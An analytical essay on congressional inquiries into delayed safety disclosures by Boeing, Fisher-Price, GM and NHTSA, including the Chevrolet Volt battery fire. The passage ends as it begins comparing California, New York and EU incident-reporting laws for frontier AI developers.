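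The minority can also insist on at least one day of witnesses of its own choosing at a House hearing, and it can publish its own material. *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014), published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee for its hearing on General Motors that year, includes memoranda from both the majority and the minority, and a letter from minority staff to GM's chief executive, Mary Barra. A 1928 law lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five members of its Senate counterpart, request information from executive agencies. It does not apply to companies, and the courts have not settled whether members can enforce it.

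### What a report can do to its target

A congressional committee cannot use a report to fine a company, order a recall, award damages or convict anyone. A court may also refuse to accept the report as evidence. In *Pearce v. E.F. Hutton Group* (1987), a federal court in Washington doubted that any congressional committee's report could be admissible against a private party, given how political Congress is.

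The target of a committee report also has little legal recourse. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members and their aides from lawsuits over a report, even a defamatory one, as the Supreme Court held in *Doe v. McMillan* (1973). The clause gives members less protection when they publicize their claims outside Congress. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Court let a scientist sue a senator over a press release and newsletters that mocked his research.

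A report does damage indirectly, by giving plaintiffs' lawyers, regulators, journalists and investors internal documents they can use to find other evidence. It can also provide the argument for a new law.

Readers should check who approved a report. A committee can vote to adopt one, and members who disagree may attach their own views. Staff can also write a report for the chair without a vote. Majority staff wrote the reports on the 737 MAX, the infant sleeper and the GM ignition switch, so no minority member had to agree to them.

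### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX so that pilots of the previous 737 could fly it with little extra training. Its larger engines affected how it handled in some situations, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the air meets the wing.

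On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar failure, killing 157.

The pending standard was a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decision on what extra training airlines must give pilots who moved from the older 737 to the MAX. Boeing wanted training that pilots could complete on a computer, without time in a flight simulator. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

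Boeing had evidence that MCAS could be dangerous well before the FAA agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. At a meeting in June 2013, employees noted that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification and training work, and they proposed describing it to outsiders as part of an existing system. Boeing asked the FAA to approve the omission from the manual in March 2016.

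The FAA settled on computer-based training, and its July 2017 report on the subject did not mention MCAS. Most pilots learned the name from a message Boeing sent to airlines on November 10, 2018, twelve days after the first crash. Later that month Boeing said publicly that the MAX was as safe as any plane that had ever flown.

Boeing also delayed disclosing a simpler fault. In August 2017 it discovered that an alert meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX planes. It planned to fix the alert in a later software update and did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing explained that pilots did not need the alert to fly safely.

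The House committee found that Boeing had "withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers, and 737 MAX pilots," according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The committee also blamed the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight." An FAA analysis in December 2018 had estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

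Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The committee answered that two crashes of a compliant plane in under five months proved the regulatory system was flawed. That is a good argument for changing the rules, but it does not show what Boeing knew before the crashes. The simulator test and the 2013 meeting are much better evidence of that.

Some critics of the airlines blamed the pilots, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure pointed out that both captains who died had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same problem on the same plane and landed safely after a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, worked out which switches to use. That flight shows that a crew could survive the fault, but a safe design should not depend on having a third pilot on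 board.

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. The total consisted of a $243.6 million fine, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for the training decision, which supported the most important part of the committee's case. But the Justice Department said that the conspiracy began only in November 2016, that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. The committee had blamed Boeing's management much more broadly.

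The criminal case ended without a conviction. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots, Mark Forkner, in 2022. In 2024, prosecutors accused Boeing of breaching the settlement, and a judge rejected the guilty plea that followed. He dismissed the charge in November 2025 after the Justice Department made a new agreement with the company.

Congress changed the law more quickly. In December 2020, with bipartisan support, it required companies seeking approval for airliners to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can alter a plane's path without a pilot's command. The committee had criticized Boeing for leaving out such information.

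### The Rock 'n Play sleeper

Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play in October 2009 as a place where babies could sleep all night. It held them at about a 30-degree angle, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended a firm crib mattress. The House Oversight Committee opened its inquiry on August 13, 2019, four months after the company recalled the product, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on CPSC's Decision* (2021).

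The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021) describes early warnings to Fisher-Price about its inclined sleeper. In June 2010 an Australian regulator emailed the company that promoting the product for sleep conflicted with accepted practice. In 2011 Canada's health agency refused to let the company market it as a sleeper. Fisher-Price tested the word "Soother" on expectant mothers, found that they were less interested in buying one, and stopped selling the product in Canada.

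In October 2012 a mother told Fisher-Price that her two-month-old son had stopped breathing in a Rock 'n Play the year before and had started again when she picked him up. In December the company learned that a 15-week-old had died in one, though the autopsy found no specific cause. Roy Benaroch, a pediatrician, wrote to the company in February 2013 that parents were routinely putting babies to sleep in the product and that this was unsafe. After he wrote a second time, Fisher-Price replied that the Rock 'n Play complied with all applicable standards.

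Fisher-Price helped shape those standards. In 2010 the CPSC proposed limiting the angle of infant sleep products to five degrees, which would have ruled out the Rock 'n Play. The company asked the Commission to change the proposal to accommodate its design. The Commission instead excluded inclined sleepers from the rule and suggested that ASTM International, a private standards body, write a separate voluntary standard. A Fisher-Price engineer led the committee that wrote it. The standard, published in 2015, set a limit of 30 degrees, and in 2017 the CPSC proposed making it mandatory.

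By February 2018 Fisher-Price had reported 14 deaths to the CPSC, but it denied that the product was defective or had caused any of them. CPSC staff counted 17. One official wrote to a colleague that the commissioners were "going to flip" when they saw the number.

Parents heard much less. In May 2018 the CPSC advised them to use the restraints in inclined sleepers because babies had died. Section 6(b) restricted the agency from naming the manufacturer, and the alert did not mention the Rock 'n Play. The Commission named the product in a warning on April 5, 2019, and Fisher-Price recalled all 4.7 million sleepers a week later.

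The committee's staff concluded that Fisher-Price had ignored repeated warnings and that more than 50 infants had died in the sleeper, which earned at least $200 million. Mattel's chief executive, Ynon Kreiz, testified under oath that the sleeper was safe when parents followed the instructions. The company's consultants had calculated a lower risk of death in the sleeper than in cribs and bassinets. A CPSC official told investigators that the comparison was unsound, partly because it relied on crib sales and so missed the many cribs that families hand down or buy secondhand.

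Chuck Scothon, who ran Fisher-Price, told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that the company reported incidents to the CPSC within 24 hours of learning about them. The staff report does not accuse the company of reporting late, and accepts that the Commission also knew of injuries and deaths as early as 2012. It mainly criticizes Fisher-Price for continuing to sell the product for overnight sleep and leaving parents uninformed. Section 6(b) restrained the Commission but did not stop the company from warning its own customers.

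The staff report is less convincing about why the CPSC kept quiet. It attributes the silence to section 6(b), yet in April 2019 the Commission used the law's exception for public health and safety to give Fisher-Price only 24 hours' notice of the warning. The Commission could have tried this earlier, although with weaker evidence. By April 2019, a medical study it had commissioned had recently produced preliminary findings that inclined sleepers could be unsafe.

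The staff also suggest that the product might still have been on sale in 2021 if the CPSC had not accidentally sent Consumer Reports data identifying it. The timing partly supports this. The magazine asked the Commission for comment on April 1, the Commission sent Fisher-Price a draft warning the same day, and the company proposed a recall on April 4. But a CPSC official also cited the preliminary study results and new reports of deaths, so publicity probably sped up a recall that was becoming hard to avoid.

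Fisher-Price's head of product safety told investigators that the April warning surprised her because the company and the CPSC had been "working on an ASTM standard." ASTM members were then voting on a new label about babies rolling over. The company was therefore negotiating the wording of a warning label while it knew of at least 14 deaths that it had not told parents about.

The CPSC approved a mandatory rule for infant sleep products days before the June 2021 hearing, as Consumer Reports' *Letter to House Oversight Committee on Fisher-Price* (2021) noted. In May 2022 Congress banned sleepers that incline by more than ten degrees, but it did not adopt the staff's recommendation to repeal section 6(b). The recall worked poorly. At least eight more babies died in sleepers that families had kept before Fisher-Price and the CPSC announced the recall again in January 2023.

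### GM's ignition switch and the regulator's files

In February 2014 GM began recalling Chevrolet Cobalts and other small cars because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This shut off the power steering and could disable the air bags. GM's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. The company admitted it had known about the problem for at least a decade. The House Energy and Commerce Committee also wanted to know why NHTSA had not found it.

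In September 2014, the Republican majority on the House Energy and Commerce Committee reported that NHTSA had "ample information to identify a potential safety defect as early as 2007" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2014). That year the agency received a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a Cobalt crash that had killed two teenage girls. The trooper linked the air bags' failure to inflate to the ignition switch. Lowy and Krishner's *Safety agency mishandled GM recall, House panel says* (2014) reports that two outside investigations commissioned by NHTSA reached the same conclusion.

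In September 2007 the head of NHTSA's Defects Assessment Division proposed investigating why air bags in these cars were not inflating. A review panel turned him down that November because it saw no trend. Claybrook, a former head of the agency, responded to the committee's memorandum in *Statement by Joan Claybrook on the GM/NHTSA Cobalt Investigations* (2014). She counts 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 field reports that were available at the time.

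No one at NHTSA seems to have put the evidence together. One of the outside reports mentioned a GM bulletin telling dealers that the switch could shut off the engine, but HeraldNet's *House panel* reports that NHTSA's investigators told the committee they learned of the bulletin only after the recall. The investigators also relied on an outdated understanding of how air bags worked. The committee in effect applied constructive knowledge to a regulator, judging it by what its staff would have known if they had read and shared their own files.

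NHTSA defended its defects program to senators as "aggressive and effective" and opened an investigation into whether GM had reported on time. It later fined the company $35 million, then the legal maximum. But by 2015, according to IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case*, the agency had admitted that its investigators did not share all their information and failed to follow up on trends in its data, and that it did not hold GM to account for supplying inadequate information.

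In September 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle criminal charges over concealing the defect. That December Congress tripled the maximum fine that NHTSA could impose. No pending standard covered the ignition switch, so the committee did not have to consider whether anyone had kept quiet to influence one.

### The questions the committees asked

The committees asked similar questions about delay, though none published a test for when it was unreasonable. They asked when the evidence reached someone who could act on it and how strong it was by then. They compared what that person told others in private with what the public heard. In the Boeing and Fisher-Price inquiries, they also looked at what the company stood to gain from the standard.

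| | Boeing 737 MAX | Rock 'n Play | GM ignition switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew | Boeing employees from 2012; the FAA knew of MCAS but lacked important details | Fisher-Price had warnings from 2010 and reports of harm from 2012; the CPSC also knew of deaths by 2012 | GM for at least a decade; NHTSA had the evidence in 2007 but did not connect it |
| Strength of the evidence | A simulator test with a result the pilot judged catastrophic, then a crash | Medical advice and foreign warnings, then 14 reported deaths with disputed causes | A trooper's report and outside investigations pointing to the switch, but no trend that NHTSA's panel recognized |
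| Who was told privately | The FAA, incompletely | The CPSC | NHTSA, incompletely by GM but also by the trooper and its own contractors |
| What was said publicly meanwhile | Pilots' manuals omitted MCAS; after the first crash Boeing called the plane safe | Fisher-Price sold it for overnight sleep; the CPSC's 2018 alert did not name it | No public warning of the air bag danger until the 2014 recall |
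| Interest in the pending standard | Shown, and documents link it to how Boeing described MCAS | Shown by the 2010 letter; its link to the silence about deaths is inferred | No pending standard |

Nearly every company would prefer a standard that its product already meets, so an interest in the outcome proves little. The Boeing evidence is unusually strong because employees wrote down the connection between training requirements and how they would describe MCAS. Fisher-Price's 2010 letter shows that the company wanted a rule to fit its product, but at that time it had not received any of the reports of harm that the committee describes. The staff report also does not establish whether the letter came before or after the Australian regulator's email.

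A congressional inquiry would probably judge the battery company's first two weeks favorably, because the company investigated promptly and filed its report on August 11. The company would have much more trouble explaining a September meeting where its lobbyist told Senate staff that the packs passed every UL test, particularly if an email showed that someone had chosen those words to keep the hot-charging test out of the law.

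### Hindsight and party

Investigators begin after people have been hurt, and they read old documents knowing which warning came true. This knowledge can distort their judgment. In a 1975 study, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of unfamiliar historical events and told some of them how each had ended. Those who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

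This defense is strongest for NHTSA's panel, which compared the Cobalt with similar cars and concluded that the number of complaints did not stand out. The agency received tens of thousands of complaints a year about all kinds of vehicles, and most did not lead to a recall. A committee that examines only the Cobalt file will not see how many similar files led to no recall.

However, some of the people who gave warnings could not have been influenced by hindsight. The Wisconsin trooper identified the switch seven years before the recall, and Benaroch called the Rock 'n Play unsafe six years before Fisher-Price withdrew it. Their warnings show that a reasonable person could have recognized the danger at the time, while the number of later deaths shows only how much harm the delay did.

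The accusation of party bias also has some basis. Airline Weekly reported that Republicans on the Transportation Committee called the Democrats' Boeing report "partisan." House Republicans released the report criticizing NHTSA while a Democrat was president. The same day, a Democratic-led Senate panel held its own hearing on auto safety. Its chair, Claire McCaskill, had proposed removing the limit on fines for car companies. Lowy and Krishner note that her bill would also have allowed life sentences for some violations that killed people.

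The parties disagreed less about the Rock 'n Play. Michael Cloud, who spoke first for the Republicans, said inclined sleepers appeared to be unsafe and criticized Fisher-Price for not consulting pediatricians. He objected that courts are better suited to compensating victims and punishing companies. He has a point, since a defendant in court can cross-examine witnesses and challenge evidence, while Mattel's executives often could not finish a sentence at the hearing. But a court would not normally have considered whether Congress should repeal section 6(b). Cloud also complained that the committee had neglected other subjects, including the southern border and the origins of COVID-19. That complaint is about priorities and does not affect the findings.

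Defenders of these inquiries reply that anyone can check the documents without accepting the committee's conclusions. The Transportation Committee put its interview transcripts online. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Document Binder Index* (2014) lists exhibits for the GM hearing, including the company's letters to NHTSA about the recall. The Daily Herald's *U.S. failed to investigate GM despite troubling data* used documents the committee released to report that the Cobalt had four times as many air bag warranty claims as competing cars. That figure weakens the panel's defense that it could see no trend.

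The reply has limits, because a committee decides which documents to publish. A reader can confirm that someone wrote a damning email but may not be able to tell whether colleagues answered it the next day. Findings by bodies with no stake in the committee's politics are therefore a better check. The Transportation Department's inspector general examined NHTSA separately, and *Audit Reports* describes the agency's methods for collecting and analyzing safety data as inadequate. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* adds that, according to the audit, NHTSA staff failed to note the possible role of the ignition switch in a report GM had given them in 2007. The outside evidence on Boeing is mixed. The company's admission supports the finding that it deceived the FAA about MCAS, but the Justice Department's statement about senior management is a reason for caution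 about how high in the company the committee placed the blame.

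## The Chevrolet Volt fire and the fuel economy talks of 2011

In the Chevrolet Volt case, the committee mainly suspected the regulator of knowing more than it told the public, whereas the Boeing and Fisher-Price inquiries mainly concerned companies. A Volt caught fire in June 2011, about three weeks after NHTSA crash-tested it, and the public did not hear about the fire until November. In between, the Obama administration announced an agreement with carmakers on fuel economy standards for model years 2017 to 2025. The government also owned a large share of General Motors, which made the car.

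The Volt ran for about 35 miles on a lithium-ion battery before a small gasoline engine took over. GM showed the concept in January 2007, two years before Barack Obama became president. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* puts federal aid to the old and new GM at more than $50 billion. Representative Jim Jordan said in January 2012 that the government still owned 26 percent of the company. Financial Advisor's *Volt Delay Shows Unnatural Obama GM Ties Republicans Say* gives 32 percent. The lower figure probably counts shares GM might still have had to issue.

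Under the pending joint rule, NHTSA would set fuel economy requirements and EPA would limit greenhouse gas emissions. On July 29, 2011, President Obama announced that thirteen carmakers, including GM, had accepted a target equivalent to 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025. The bargaining took place before the agencies had published a proposal, when the law restricts private talks least.

### From the crash test to the repair

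The table combines dates from the Federal Register with two records of the fire. *Chevrolet Volt Battery Incident Overview Report* (Smith, 2012) gives NHTSA's technical account. The House Oversight Committee's *Volt Vehicle Fire* (2012) is the transcript of the hearing that Jordan's subcommittee held on January 25, 2012.

| Date | The Volt | The fuel economy rule |
|---|---|---|
| May 12, 2011 | MGA Research, a contractor in Wisconsin, crashes a Volt sideways into a pole for NHTSA | Talks under way |
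| June 6 | MGA staff find that the car has burned over the weekend; NHTSA learns the same day | Talks continue |
| June 13–14 | Hughes Associates, a fire consultancy, inspects the scene | |
| July | Hughes reports that the fire most likely began in the Volt | |
| July 29 | | The President announces the agreement |
| August 9 | | The agencies publish a notice describing the planned rule |
| September 21 | NHTSA repeats the crash test; no fire follows in three weeks | |
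| October | | NHTSA's head testifies to Jordan's subcommittee about the standards |
| November 11 | Bloomberg News reports the June fire and NHTSA confirms it | |
| November 24 | A battery from a new series of tests catches fire | |
| November 25 | NHTSA opens a formal defect investigation | |
| December 1 | | The agencies publish the proposed rule |
| December 22 | NHTSA crash-tests a Volt with GM's reinforcement | |
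| January 20, 2012 | NHTSA closes the investigation | |
| February 13 | | The comment period ends |
| August 28 | | The agencies announce the final rule |

NHTSA therefore kept the fire from the public for 158 days, a little over five months. Jordan repeatedly said six months, which is closer to the time NHTSA took to open a formal investigation.

In the May test, a structural part under the driver's seat pushed into the battery compartment, damaged the battery and broke its cooling system. The test also required staff to roll the car in quarter turns and hold it for five minutes in each position, which could spread coolant onto the battery's electronics. The coolant could conduct electricity and cause a short circuit. Smith reports that nobody noticed the intrusion at the time, though photographs show orange drops of leaked coolant. Staff parked the car outside without discharging the main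 battery.

No one saw the fire, which also destroyed three other vehicles. Local officials first considered arson, according to NHTSA's written testimony to the subcommittee. Jordan called the event an explosion, and GM's chief executive, Daniel Akerson, insisted it was only a fire. Hughes found that a release of pressure, probably from gas escaping the battery cells, had dislodged the windshield before the car burned, so Jordan's word was less of an exaggeration than Akerson suggested.

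GM almost certainly knew about the fire well before the public did, but witnesses and members of Congress disagreed about when it found out. NHTSA's administrator, David Strickland, testified that his agency told GM on June 6. Two Republicans, Mike Kelly and Ann Marie Buerkle, spoke as though the agency had not. Akerson gave no date but described GM's part in the investigation over the summer. According to Smith, GM representatives were at the battery inspection that followed Hughes's July finding.

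NHTSA had trouble reproducing the fire. After the September crash failed to damage the battery, it worked with the Departments of Energy and Defense to develop a way to strike battery packs directly. It tested three packs in mid-November. One threw out sparks and flames when technicians turned it upside down. Another caught fire a week after the impact, and the fire also burned a third pack and the storage shed. In December, technicians released coolant into a pack that had not been struck and deliberately short-circuited it, and it caught fire six days later. Smith nevertheless concludes that NHTSA never fully replicated the June event.

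When NHTSA opened the defect investigation, its *Post-Crash EV Fire Hazard* (2011) recorded three of the agency's own tests and no complaints, crashes or injuries. NHTSA rarely opens an investigation without evidence from the road. Automotive Fleet reported that GM responded on November 28 with new measures for owners and for battery research. The company offered owners a loan car, or a buyback if that did not satisfy them.

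GM designed a reinforcement to protect the battery. Its draft bulletin, *Enhancements for Side Impact Pole Performance* (2012), describes a structural part intruding about 50 millimeters into the battery. The bulletin calls the repair a "customer satisfaction program," not a safety recall. NHTSA closed its investigation of 14,735 cars a week after GM supplied the draft, and it still had no report of a fire after a crash on the road (NHTSA's *Post-Crash EV Fire Hazard* (2012)).

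### The argument for a political motive

Jordan presented his theory as a question. He asked how far the government's conflict of interest had affected its duty to inform consumers, and he acknowledged that the committee did not yet know whether GM had received special treatment. His staff had set out much of the argument in the House Oversight Committee's *Government Motors* (2012), dated a week before the hearing. The majority's inference depends on five premises:

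1. NHTSA knew about the fire on June 6 but disclosed it only when a reporter found out.
2. The administration had financial and political reasons to protect GM and the Volt.
3. NHTSA was negotiating fuel economy standards during the same months, and those standards relied on cars like the Volt.
4. Strickland could have told Congress in October, when he testified about the standards, but did not.
5. NHTSA treated GM more gently than it had treated Toyota, in which the government owned no shares.

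Jordan asked Strickland whether he had stayed silent because he feared the news would hurt Volt sales or the negotiations. Strickland answered, "Absolutely not."

Strickland did not dispute the dates behind the first premise. He said that NHTSA had been close to disclosing the fire anyway and had helped the reporters get their facts right. The battery tests scheduled for mid-November suggest that the investigation was nearing a decision, but nobody can check whether NHTSA would then have announced the fire. Bloomberg's reporting evidently determined when the fire became public.

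He gave two reasons for the delay. The stronger was that engineers needed time to identify which vehicle had started the fire, understand how, and judge whether drivers were in danger. That explains the delay well for June and reasonably well for July, but less well for the following three months, because by then NHTSA had a preliminary cause and could have announced it as preliminary.

Strickland also claimed that telling the public before the agency had decided whether the car was dangerous would have been irresponsible and "frankly illegal." NHTSA's conduct contradicts this. It confirmed the fire two weeks before it opened a defect investigation and ten weeks before it reached a conclusion. On December 6, while the investigation was still open, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood said publicly that the Volt was safe. If officials could reassure buyers before a decision, they could also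 have told them about the fire. NHTSA is not bound by disclosure restrictions like those in section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, and the evidence came from its own test, not from GM's confidential files.

The government did have an interest in the Volt, as the second premise holds, but that does not prove that anyone acted on it. Besides owning the shares, the government offered Volt buyers a $7,500 tax credit and had set a goal of a million electric vehicles on the road by 2015. Several cabinet members had attended a Volt event, as Kelly showed with photographs. Akerson denied asking the administration for secrecy and said it had no presence in GM's boardroom during his time there. He was "quite sure" that his staff had not asked either, though he would not swear to it with complete certainty.

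Akerson also argued that two months of bad publicity showed GM had not received favors. This is a weak answer, because the publicity began only after the fire became public.

The third premise is half right. Strickland confirmed that NHTSA was working on the standards in June but denied that they relied on electric cars. The fuel economy statute forbids NHTSA from considering the fuel economy of electric cars when it sets a standard, and requires it to treat a car like the Volt as if it ran only on gasoline. John German of the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that favors cleaner vehicles, testified that carmakers could meet the proposed standards without any plug-in cars. He gave the example of smaller turbocharged engines, which the National Research Council had expected in 2001 to improve fuel economy by 5 to 7 percent. By 2012, estimates had reached 10 to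 15 percent.

Jordan replied that EPA was surely counting on electric vehicles. He had a point, because the statutory ban applies only to NHTSA, and EPA's half of the proposal gave carmakers extra credit for selling plug-in cars. The Volt was also the administration's best-known example of where the industry was heading. Bad news about the car could have embarrassed the people announcing the July agreement, even if the 54.5 figure did not depend on the Volt.

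Jordan said that at the October hearing Kelly and Buerkle had asked specifically about the Volt and safety, while Strickland said they had asked about making cars lighter, which has nothing to do with batteries. Strickland's silence about the fire would be harder to defend if Jordan was right. But even on Strickland's account, he was discussing the safety of new fuel-saving technology with a committee that would have wanted to know about the fire.

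The comparison with Toyota is the least convincing premise. When Strickland said each investigation was different, Jordan treated this as an admission that GM had received special treatment. Strickland explained that he meant the engineering, not the procedure. The facts of the two cases would also have justified different speeds. Toyota's recalls over unintended acceleration followed fatal crashes on public roads, while Akerson said Volt owners had driven more than 25 million miles without a similar fire.

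Dennis Kucinich, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said that five months seemed like a long delay and that he favored early disclosure. But he accepted Strickland's account of the testing and saw no evidence of political interference. Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat on the full committee, found parts of the timeline "a bit shaky" but believed Strickland. He thought the attempt to connect the fire with fuel economy was ridiculous and worried that the hearing would cost autoworkers their jobs. In his *Opening Statement* (Cummings, 2012), he complained that some people opposed anything the Obama administration supported.

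### Looking for a document

Nobody at the January hearing produced a document connecting NHTSA's silence with the fuel economy talks, and Jordan had nothing like the Boeing employees' notes about MCAS. The Daily Herald's *House panel challenges gov't response on Volt* quotes the staff report as saying that the delay "coincides with the negotiation," which establishes only an overlap in time.

Kelly did show the subcommittee two emails between the government and GM. In one, Treasury officials asked GM to play down government ownership in its press releases. In the other, a member of the administration's auto task force told the company to consult the United Auto Workers about ending pension plans. Both were sent in May 2009, two years before the fire, when the government was restructuring GM. They show that officials sometimes tried to manage the company's public statements, but they are poor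 evidence of what NHTSA did in 2011.

According to The Long Tail Pipe's *GM's CEO to testify before Rep. Issa's committee on Chevy Volt fire* (2012), the committee had written to Strickland to ask when NHTSA told EPA and the President about the fire. A car blog's *House Committee to Hold Chevy Volt Safety Hearing on January 25* (2012) reports that Strickland said the White House learned of it in September. If that is accurate, the White House did not know about the fire when the President announced the agreement on July 29, and could not have been hiding it to secure the deal. NHTSA did know about the fire, but Smith gives only the month, July, for Hughes's preliminary finding, so even NHTSA may not have known by the announcement that the Volt had started it.

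In August 2012 the committee's majority published a separate staff report on how the administration had negotiated the fuel economy rules. In it, the majority accused the White House of leading the talks, favoring American carmakers and pushing aside NHTSA's experts. The House Oversight Committee's *New Report Sheds Light on Obama Administration Campaign to Strong-Arm Auto Makers* (2012) does not list the fire among the report's main findings. The majority's safety complaint was that the standards would lead to lighter cars and as many as 240 more deaths a year.

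Later that month, Jordan, Kelly and Darrell Issa, who chaired the full committee, summarized the report in a letter asking the White House's regulatory office to send the rule back. The House Oversight Committee's *Oversight Leaders Ask OIRA to Reevaluate Pending Auto Rules Negotiated in Secret* (2012) reproduces the letter, which also leaves out the fire. It quotes Mary Nichols, California's chief air regulator, on an understanding among the negotiators to "put nothing in writing, ever." One carmaker told the committee that an official had asked its representative to stop taking notes.

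These findings make the lack of a document less reassuring, because people who agree not to write things down leave little evidence. However, the note-taking incident happened in May 2009, during talks on an earlier set of standards, and it does not show that NHTSA's investigators also avoided writing things down. They left a detailed technical record of the Volt tests.

The August report also fits poorly with Jordan's theory. If EPA and California had sidelined NHTSA in the negotiations, NHTSA had less to gain by hiding a fire to protect them. Jordan could answer that the agency's political superiors still wanted a deal, but he would need evidence that they had influenced the investigation. Strickland swore that nobody had tried to influence it. The political motive is possible but unproven by what the committee published, and the criticism that NHTSA waited too long does not depend on any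 motive.

### Whether anyone had a duty to speak

GM never decided that the Volt had a safety-related defect, so it had to file a defect report with NHTSA only if it should have concluded that there was one. It could argue that only one damaged car had burned, that a repeat test had produced no fire, and that no customer had reported a fire.

Akerson also stressed that anyone in a crashed Volt would have had a week or more to get out. This only partly answers the safety concern, because the vehicle safety statute covers "nonoperational safety," which includes a parked car that catches fire. A damaged Volt could have burned down a repair shop or an owner's garage. The legal issue was whether this risk was unreasonable, and a fire that NHTSA's engineers struggled to reproduce is weak evidence that it was.

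The case for a report became stronger after the battery fire on November 24, but NHTSA opened its investigation the next day and eventually found no defect trend (Automotive Fleet, 2012). GM therefore probably did not break the reporting rule. An earlier report would have told NHTSA little it did not already know. It would mainly have affected the owners, whom GM would have had to notify.

NHTSA also had no fixed deadline for warning the public. Strickland told Kucinich that the agency had no obligation to announce isolated incidents before it found an unreasonable risk, although it would always warn people about an imminent one. This described his legal position more accurately than his claim that disclosure was illegal.

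The fire had some relevance to the fuel economy rule, because NHTSA considers safety when it sets these standards. In *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. NHTSA* (1992), the D.C. Circuit sent a fuel economy decision back to NHTSA because the agency had not adequately explained its claim that the standard would not reduce safety. But that case concerned whether a standard would push people into smaller cars. A battery fire would matter in the same way only if the new rule pushed carmakers toward batteries, and NHTSA had to set its half of the rule without considering electric cars. The fire was more relevant to EPA's credits for plug-in cars.

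The doctrine that agencies must disclose the data behind a rule would not have helped Jordan much. The fire became public on November 11, almost three weeks before the agencies published their proposal, and NHTSA released its technical findings while comments were still open. Anyone who thought the Volt's battery undermined EPA's credits could say so on the record. The silence about the fire mattered more to the private bargaining before July 29. GM and NHTSA knew about the fire then. The hearing did not establish whether the other carmakers or EPA also knew, and no law required NHTSA to tell them.

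No law required Strickland to tell Congress about the fire, either, so under the reasoning in Safavian's case his silence was probably not criminal concealment. That reasoning would not have protected a false answer. In its letter, the committee asked whether Strickland stood by his testimony that the fuel economy rules would be "safety neutral," but his testimony was a prediction, and one unexplained fire could hardly make it a lie.

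Discussion of drivers and legislators drew the hearing's attention away from those most exposed to a delayed fire, the tow truck operators, repair shops and salvage yards that might store a wrecked Volt beside other cars for weeks. Issa raised them briefly with Akerson. GM's instructions at the time were to disconnect the main battery after a crash, not to discharge it. German had written that every junkyard knew to discharge a battery pack, but he admitted under questioning that he should have written "disconnect or discharge."

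The strongest criticism of the delay is that NHTSA began working with the National Fire Protection Association on guidance for these workers only in November, although by the end of July it had a preliminary finding that a damaged Volt could ignite weeks after a crash. NHTSA could have sent salvage yards a short notice advising them to park wrecked Volts away from other vehicles until investigators knew more, without calling the car defective. GM could have sent the same advice.

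## What frontier AI developers and their government testers must disclose

NHTSA learned of the Volt's fire risk because it crashed the car itself. The companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of the day, also run most of the safety tests on them. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring these companies to report some dangerous incidents. The United States has no such federal law, and the federal unit that tests AI models stopped publishing its findings in June 2026.

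A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models, as defined by the relevant law. California's and New York's laws cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used 10^25 operations, a tenth as many.

### Three reporting laws

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, makes *critical safety incidents* reportable. The state's Office of Emergency Services must give developers and the public a way to report them, according to the California Legislature's *SB53 Artificial intelligence models large developers*. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. If the threat is imminent, the developer must alert an authority that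 can respond, such as the police.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

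The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay." The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns that phrase into deadlines. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
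|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
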